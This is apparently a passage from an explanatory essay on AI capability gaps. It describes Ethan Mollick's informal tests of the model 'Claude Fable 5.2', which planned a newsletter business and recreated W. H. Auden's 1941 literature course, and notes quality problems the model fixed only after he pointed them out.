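| Model for parts 1 and 2, person for part 3 | 99% | 99% | 90% | 88% |

This works only if the parts separate cleanly and someone knows which part the model is bad at. That was fairly easy when models failed at whole categories of simple tasks. In an earlier essay on One Useful Thing, Mollick gave simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine as examples of what AI was still bad at. By November 2026, he thought the remaining gaps had become harder to describe.

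Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He asked it to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, if it had come from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before the model tried to run the business, so the experiment can't show whether the weakness at running a vending machine remains.

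Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. He found no major errors in the finished website, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but found none of them on its own.

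These are one expert's impressions of one model, and his tests weren't designed to find simple errors, which Fable 5.2 still made on Humanity's First Exam. The problems he describes resemble the failure on TASTE, since both involve judging quality where no fixed answer exists. They are also harder to measure than simple errors such as miscounting coffee mugs. Mollick couldn't always tell whether a problem came from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted.
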